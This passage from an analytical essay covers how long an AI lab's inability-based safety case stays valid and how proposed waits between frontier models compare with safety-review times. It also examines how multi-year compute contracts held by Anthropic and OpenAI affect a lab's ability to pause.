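The town doesn't have to decide today which forecast is right. If raising the dike takes 15 years, the town needs to start when the sea has risen by 35 centimeters at the faster rate, or 42.5 centimeters at the slower one. Starting at 35 centimeters is safe in both cases.

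A lab could give every safety measure a similar limit. For example, it might rely on ordinary filters until its models can complete tasks of a certain length, then check every customer's identity, then stop selling some capabilities. But AI capabilities can jump between measurements, and the measurements may be off by a factor of two, whereas the sea rises gradually and engineers can measure it accurately.

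### Calculating an expiry date

Suppose a lab's safety case is an argument from inability, and the lab thinks its models would become dangerous at four times their present task length. That is two doublings away, or 8 to 14 months. The lab allows one doubling for measurement error, because its present model may handle tasks twice as long as the tests indicate. It also needs three months to add safeguards.

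| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time until models reach the threshold | 8 months | 14 months |
| Time left after allowing for measurement error | 4 months | 7 months |
| Time left before work on safeguards must start | 1 month | 4 months |

Under the faster forecast, the lab can rely on the case for only one month before it has to start adding safeguards. In general, the time left is

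d × (log₂ m − e) − s,

where d is the doubling time in months, m is the threshold divided by the present task length, e is the number of doublings allowed for error, and s is the number of months needed to add safeguards.

According to the formula, at the faster pace a lab could extend the case's validity from one month to four by building the safeguards in advance, or to three by improving its tests enough to halve the allowance for error. If the safeguards took six months to build instead of three, the lab would already be two months late when it finished writing the case. For a case to last six months, the threshold would have to be about 9.5 times the present task length at the faster pace, or 4.9 times at the slower one.

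One doubling may also be too small an allowance. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. An error that large would have used up the fourfold margin before any progress.

The calculation treats progress as a smooth curve, but a lab's best model improves in steps. Suppose the lab releases a new model every six months, and each can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the last, equivalent to doubling every four months. If the next model is six months away, the lab will still be using the same model when the safety case expires, and the argument may still be sound. If the next model arrives in two weeks, the case fails before its expiry date. The new model's measured task length would be 2.8 times the old one's, and its true task length could be 5.7 times as long, which is past the threshold.

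The longest measured task length jumped in this way between mid-January and early March 2026. At one doubling every four months, the same increase would have taken five months. Measurement error may explain part of the jump, but a lab deciding whether to renew a safety case in March could not have known how much.

A safety case should expire on a set date or when a significantly stronger model is ready, whichever comes first. The date matters because attackers and users keep learning even when the model doesn't change. The lab has to write a new case before anyone uses the new model for important work. If the safeguards take three months to add, the lab must either start adding them before it has tested the model or leave the model unused until they are ready.

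### Amodei's proposed wait between models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a compulsory delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation he outlines for the most advanced AI also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

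Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and presents the wait as a speed limit to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The wait would also allow time for a safety case. In the worked example, the lab needs about 90 days to add its safeguards. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report took twelve weeks, which would just fit within 90 days but not within 60.

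Anthropic has committed to a much shorter version. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. That is long enough to run automated tests and look into a few surprising results, but probably too short for a thorough outside review.

Several critics object that even the longer wait would hardly slow progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with their best existing model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two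 months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

Both estimates use a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they aren't independent. They also measure how much the wait would slow progress, which matters less to a safety case than whether the assessment is finished before the model's first important use. A wait could allow time to finish the assessment even if it delayed superintelligence by only a few months. But Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and by these estimates the wait would not add that much time.

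In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to Anthropic's 14-day wait on moral grounds. The wait gains at most 84 days if the world is six generations of models from losing control of AI. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do, and criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait unilaterally.

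The wording also leaves gaps. A lab could argue that a new model isn't "significantly" more capable, or improve its models in many small steps that each fall short of the standard. Lifland assumes the wait would apply to every improvement, so the estimate may overstate the delay. The wait also covers only research on making models more capable. A thief could steal the new model during those 90 days, and other rules would have to cover whether the lab could sell it.

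David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as saying that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a stronger objection to compulsory audits than to the wait, which would apply only to the most advanced models. Even so, a lab with several strong models could leave one unused for three months more easily than a lab trying to catch up.

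Other critics would rather limit how labs use computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs use no more than 15 percent of their computing power for research to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year if it began in January 2027. An auditor can count chips more easily than judge a safety case, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes over which models to block. But a lab could obey the limit and still start using a dangerous model on the day it finished training.

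On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a proposal closer to a safety case. They want labs to agree on limits to AI capabilities and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit, VandeHei and Allen report. Under such a rule, the wait would end when the evidence was good enough rather than after 90 days. But someone would have to decide what counts as proof, and the lab would lose money while it waited for that decision.

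Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the bills was law in early December. The White House has separately told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The auditors will need early access to each new model to finish before the lab starts relying on it.

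## How far ahead labs commit to compute

Compute has the longest lead times of anything a lab plans, and by far the longest contracts. A lab orders chips, buildings and power years ahead, and still has to pay for them if it leaves a new model unused for three months while outsiders check its safety case.

### Lead times for chips, buildings and power

Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Buildings and power take longer. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that a data center can be running in two to three years, but that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. A lab can avoid the wait for the grid by burning gas on site, as Anthropic plans to do at some facilities, but S&P Global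 reported in May 2025 that American buyers could wait up to seven years for a turbine.

| What the lab needs | Wait before it can use it | Contract length in some of Anthropic's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12–18 months | 5 years |
| Data center | 2–3 years | 10 years, with options to extend to 20 |
| Power | 4–8 years for a new transmission line, up to 7 for a gas turbine | Up to 20 years |

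Work on chips, buildings and power can go on at the same time, so the site can open when the slowest of them is finished. If the power line takes five years and the chips take 18 months, the lab has to commit to the power three and a half years before it orders the chips, so it makes its longest commitment with the least information. A 20-year power contract also lasts as long as four successive five-year chip leases.

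Sites that already have a power connection are therefore valuable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centers, worked with several developers at five sites. This let them prepare the sites in parallel, using land, permits and grid connections the developers already had.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

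Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, appeared on October 26. Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank, and outside estimates varied widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the total at up to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

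These figures cover different things. A $750 billion total from an earlier draft of the filing also included up to $150 billion of deals still in negotiation (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic's categories overlap too, so readers could not add them to get a total.

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in an amendment of November 2, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. By November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half ($451.6 billion in total) is due by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

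Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, and it spent 58% of that revenue on compute. Its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep compute at the same share of revenue, Anthropic would have to triple its revenue.

Anthropic can still avoid some of these payments. Of the November 2 total, $213.8 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or came with a right to terminate (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). That leaves about $680 billion on firmer terms.

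Anthropic's contracts with the three largest cloud companies are among the hardest to leave. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. It can leave each agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered.

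Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, against $265.6 billion of purchase commitments. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums, which would narrow the gap.

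So far, customers have mostly used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers can increase their spending for years and then stop when a rival releases a better model, while the contract with Amazon runs until 2036.

### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. In the original May 2026 deal, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

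By October the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrived, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two versions of the deal. Under the new one, neither company can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, and the 90-day notice period then runs as before.

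If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027, and it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December to May. The deal's planning horizon is almost three years, but its commitment period is about six months. Adding $120.5 billion to the cloud minimums would therefore greatly overstate what Anthropic is bound to pay.

### OpenAI's projections to 2030

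Three figures for OpenAI's spending on compute through 2030 circulated within five months.

| Date | Amount | How the reports described it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute target given to investors |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected spending on compute |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |

The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that "infrastructure" may include things the February target left out. Comparing $600 billion with $750 billion is safer, because reports described both as compute. That is still a 25 percent increase in five months. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, says OpenAI wants the extra compute to give its models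 an edge over competitors. The remaining $106 billion of the $856 billion could reflect a different definition or another change of plan.

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because they are projections, which may include compute OpenAI has not yet ordered, while Anthropic's are mostly signed contracts. A lab can revise a projection at its next review, but it needs the supplier's agreement to cut a contract.

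OpenAI's projected cash losses for the same period fell from about $305 billion in a May estimate to $278 billion in July, although its spending rose. Its partners are financing much of the construction, so OpenAI's projected losses leave out much of the money at risk. The July presentation also assumed that revenue would grow 77 percent a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

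### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Management scientists call the basic version of this decision the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless, and running out means losing sales.

Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit idle. Suppose the seller has already ordered some amount, and P is the chance that demand won't exceed it. One more unit has a chance P of sitting idle and a chance 1 − P of meeting a need. It is worth ordering as long as Cu × (1 − P) is more than Co × P, so the best order is the amount at which

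P = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

If a missing unit of compute costs a lab three times as much as an idle one, the lab should order enough that P, the probability of covering demand, is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent.

That amount depends on how uncertain demand is. The next table models demand with a lognormal distribution, so demand is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. A log spread of 0.5 means about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median.

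| | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Log spread | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Best order, compared with median demand | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Demand at its 10th percentile | 0.53 times | 0.40 times |
| Capacity compared with demand in that case | 2.7 times | 4.0 times |

With a longer lead time, the lab orders more and has more idle capacity if demand falls short. The table assumes that each year's surprises are unrelated. If the lab is instead wrong about the growth rate, the spread doubles to 1.0 in the second year. The best order is then almost twice the median, and if demand is at the 10th percentile, the lab has seven times the capacity it needs.

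The result also assumes that a dollar of missing compute costs a lab three times as much as a dollar of idle compute, which is hard to justify from revenue alone. Anthropic took in about $1.72 for every dollar of compute in the third quarter. If a shortage had lost only that revenue, each missing dollar of compute would have cost the company 72 cents, and each idle dollar would have cost it a full dollar. The best order would then have been at the 42nd percentile of forecast demand, below the median. Compute that serves customers earns more than this average, because the average includes compute for research. But to reach a ratio of three, a lab would probably also have to count customers who never come back, or research that falls behind a rival's.

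A lab that can rent chips at short notice has less reason to order early. If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than compute under a long contract, each unit the lab is short costs it an extra half of the contract price, and it should order only up to the 33rd percentile of its forecast demand. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. If those prices were 50 percent higher, the extra cost would have been $1.7 billion, or about a tenth of revenue. That estimate excludes losses from any customers it could not serve.

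### Why the risk of bankruptcy changes the order

The newsvendor rule treats an $80 billion loss as exactly twice as bad as a $40 billion loss. For a lab, the larger loss could be far worse than that if it leads to bankruptcy.

Suppose median demand is 100 units of compute. Each unit costs $1 billion whether or not the lab uses it, and each unit in use brings in $2 billion. The lab has $50 billion in cash. If it orders one year ahead, the rule gives 140 units. At the 10th percentile of demand, its revenue is $105 billion, and its cash covers the $35 billion loss. If it orders two years ahead, the rule gives 161 units. Revenue at the 10th percentile is then $81 billion, and the $80 billion loss bankrupts the lab. To survive that case, it can order at most about 130 units.

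According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that having too little compute could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while having too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still meet its obligations if growth is slow.

This could mean that Anthropic orders as much as it would use in that scenario, or as much as it could pay for. In the example, the lab would order 40 units under the first reading and run short nine times in ten, while under the second it would order 130. The second reading fits the stated purpose better. Under that reading, a lab can also order more by raising more cash.

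Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the six months after those remarks, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. Annualized revenue grew by roughly the same proportion, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. The company may therefore be as cautious as before relative to its size, although recent revenue is an uncertain guide to what customers will buy in 2030.

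Labs have serious reasons to buy compute early. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and that it has underestimated its needs. Its early commitments also paid off as revenue grew. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of its revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to. A lab that waits may also lose a site with a grid connection to a competitor.

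The success of that bet is weak evidence that such bets are wise, since a lab that committed as heavily but grew slowly would not be preparing to sell shares. A delay in growth could be enough to ruin a lab. If it expects revenue to triple every year and the growth arrives a year late, it has a third of the revenue it planned for and the same bills.

The risk of bankruptcy can also lead a lab to order more compute. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once an order is large enough to ruin the company, suppliers and lenders bear most of the cost of making it larger. Managers who want the company to survive will order less than the rule suggests, while owners willing to gamble may prefer more. Suppliers and lenders know this and set their terms accordingly.

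### Keeping a long horizon with a shorter commitment

A lab can plan for 2032 without committing to payments that run until 2032, but then someone else has to bear the risk that the lab won't need the compute.

Exit clauses move that risk to the supplier, as in the SpaceX deal. Suppliers accept them most readily during a shortage. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the chips, and Elon Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic’s". The clause also protects SpaceX, which can take the chips back for its own models or for a customer who pays more. If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would start losing capacity in April. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that nearly all payments under Anthropic's conditional contracts fall after September 2027, so most of the capacity from those contracts would probably arrive too late to replace what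 SpaceX took back.

**Staged delivery** lets a lab make part of its decision about compute later. Anthropic secures buildings early and puts off its larger chip purchases. Because it uses four families of chip, it can wait to see which is best. A lab that does this loses some money if it never needs the building.

Guarantors also commit in stages. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had proposed to guarantee as much as $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, covering only the first half of the site. Backers can decide on the second half once they know more, so OpenAI cannot yet count on having it.

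If a lab can resell unused compute, it loses less on each idle unit, so it makes sense to order more. In the example with a two-year lead time, a lab that expects to recover 60 percent of the cost of unused compute should order 2.3 times median demand instead of 1.6 times. But if demand falls across the whole industry, every lab will try to sell at once and the resale price may collapse. At the 10th percentile of demand, the lab would have almost six times the compute it needs, compared with four times if it had not counted on resale.

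Leasing shifts some of the risk that chips go out of date to the chips' owner. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion. Anthropic owes rent until a lease ends, but after a five-year lease, the owner has to find another use for the chips. Anthropic's power arrangements leave it with more of the risk, because some last 20 years, require payment even for unused capacity and pass on the full cost of fuel with no cap.

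**Supplier guarantees** make outsiders more willing to lend. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys one group of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guarantees most of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and would then cover what the guaranteed lenders were still owed.

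Lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part of the debt and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Epoch AI notes that the 2.75-point gap also reflects who gets repaid first, so the guarantee lowers the rate by at most that much. On $24 billion of debt, it would save up to $660 million a year. Google supports data center leases in a similar way, promising to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

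| Arrangement | Who bears the risk if the lab needs less compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit clause | The supplier, once the notice period ends | The supplier may be able to leave too |
| Staged delivery | The lab for finished stages, nobody for later ones | Later stages may cost more or never come |
| Resale | The lab, less what it recovers | Prices fall when other labs are selling |
| Lease | The lab until the lease ends, then the owner | The lab pays rent on idle chips |
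| Supplier guarantee | The lab while it can pay, then the guarantor and lenders | The guarantor may have lent to or invested in the same lab |

Neither a guarantee nor a loan shortens the lab's commitment. Broadcom also finances Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion in notes. The 9 percent interest compounds instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 after five years.

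These arrangements also concentrate risk in a few companies. Google sells compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it, has agreed to finance it further and guarantees rent on buildings it uses. If demand for Anthropic's models fell sharply, Google could lose money on all four.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Those loans are good evidence about lenders in early 2026, but Nvidia's retreat came later in August. In November, Anthropic added a warning that if its suppliers lost their financing, they might deliver contracted capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

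### Whether compute contracts make it harder to slow down

Deciding to delay a model for safety would not release Anthropic from any of its three large cloud agreements. The company owes the minimum payments whether or not it delays, so the cost of a delay is the lost revenue. The contracts reduce how much revenue a lab can lose before it runs out of money.

A lab should be able to afford a short delay. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei has proposed, it would keep selling its existing models and its chips would stay busy. When OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models, its researchers' total compute use stayed almost the same. Even if Anthropic earned nothing for three months, it could cover its compute commitments for that time, about $18 billion at the current yearly rate, from the $131.9 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of September,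 though it would also have to pay its staff and other bills.

A slowdown that stopped revenue growth would be much harder to survive. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion, against $451.6 billion of commitments. The $163 billion gap, which doesn't include any other costs, is more than all its cash and short-term investments. Anthropic could narrow the gap by canceling the SpaceX agreements and other contracts it can terminate. It could also try to raise more money, but investors might not want to fund a lab that had stopped growing.

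Some of Anthropic's financing would shrink at the same time. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google, but Google can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A lab that took less compute for safety reasons could therefore lose money it needed to get through the slowdown.

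Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before it signed the Google, Amazon and SpaceX agreements. These contracts therefore probably did not cause the decision, though Anthropic may already have expected to need them. They do make the commitment more expensive to restore.

In an industry-wide slowdown, customers could not leave for a rival that kept going. But every lab would have spare capacity at once, so resale prices would fall, and chipmakers and cloud companies could lose both sales and the money they had guaranteed. Those companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the slowdown. These effects would be smaller if the rules restricted only the training of new models and let labs keep selling existing ones.

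Compute that a lab has already paid for can also help with safety. A contract requires the lab to pay for chips, but the lab can usually choose what to run on them. If it stops a training run, it can use the chips to test the model or study how to control it, at little extra cost beyond power and staff.

A lab that wants to be able to slow down could keep a separate cash reserve. Anthropic would need about $35 billion to cover six months of commitments. A lab could also ask suppliers for a clause that suspends minimum payments during a safety delay and extends the contract by the same number of months. The supplier would still get its money, but later, and would want a higher price for the risk. A lab has to negotiate such a clause before it signs, because a supplier that is already owed the full minimum has little reason to agree to one.
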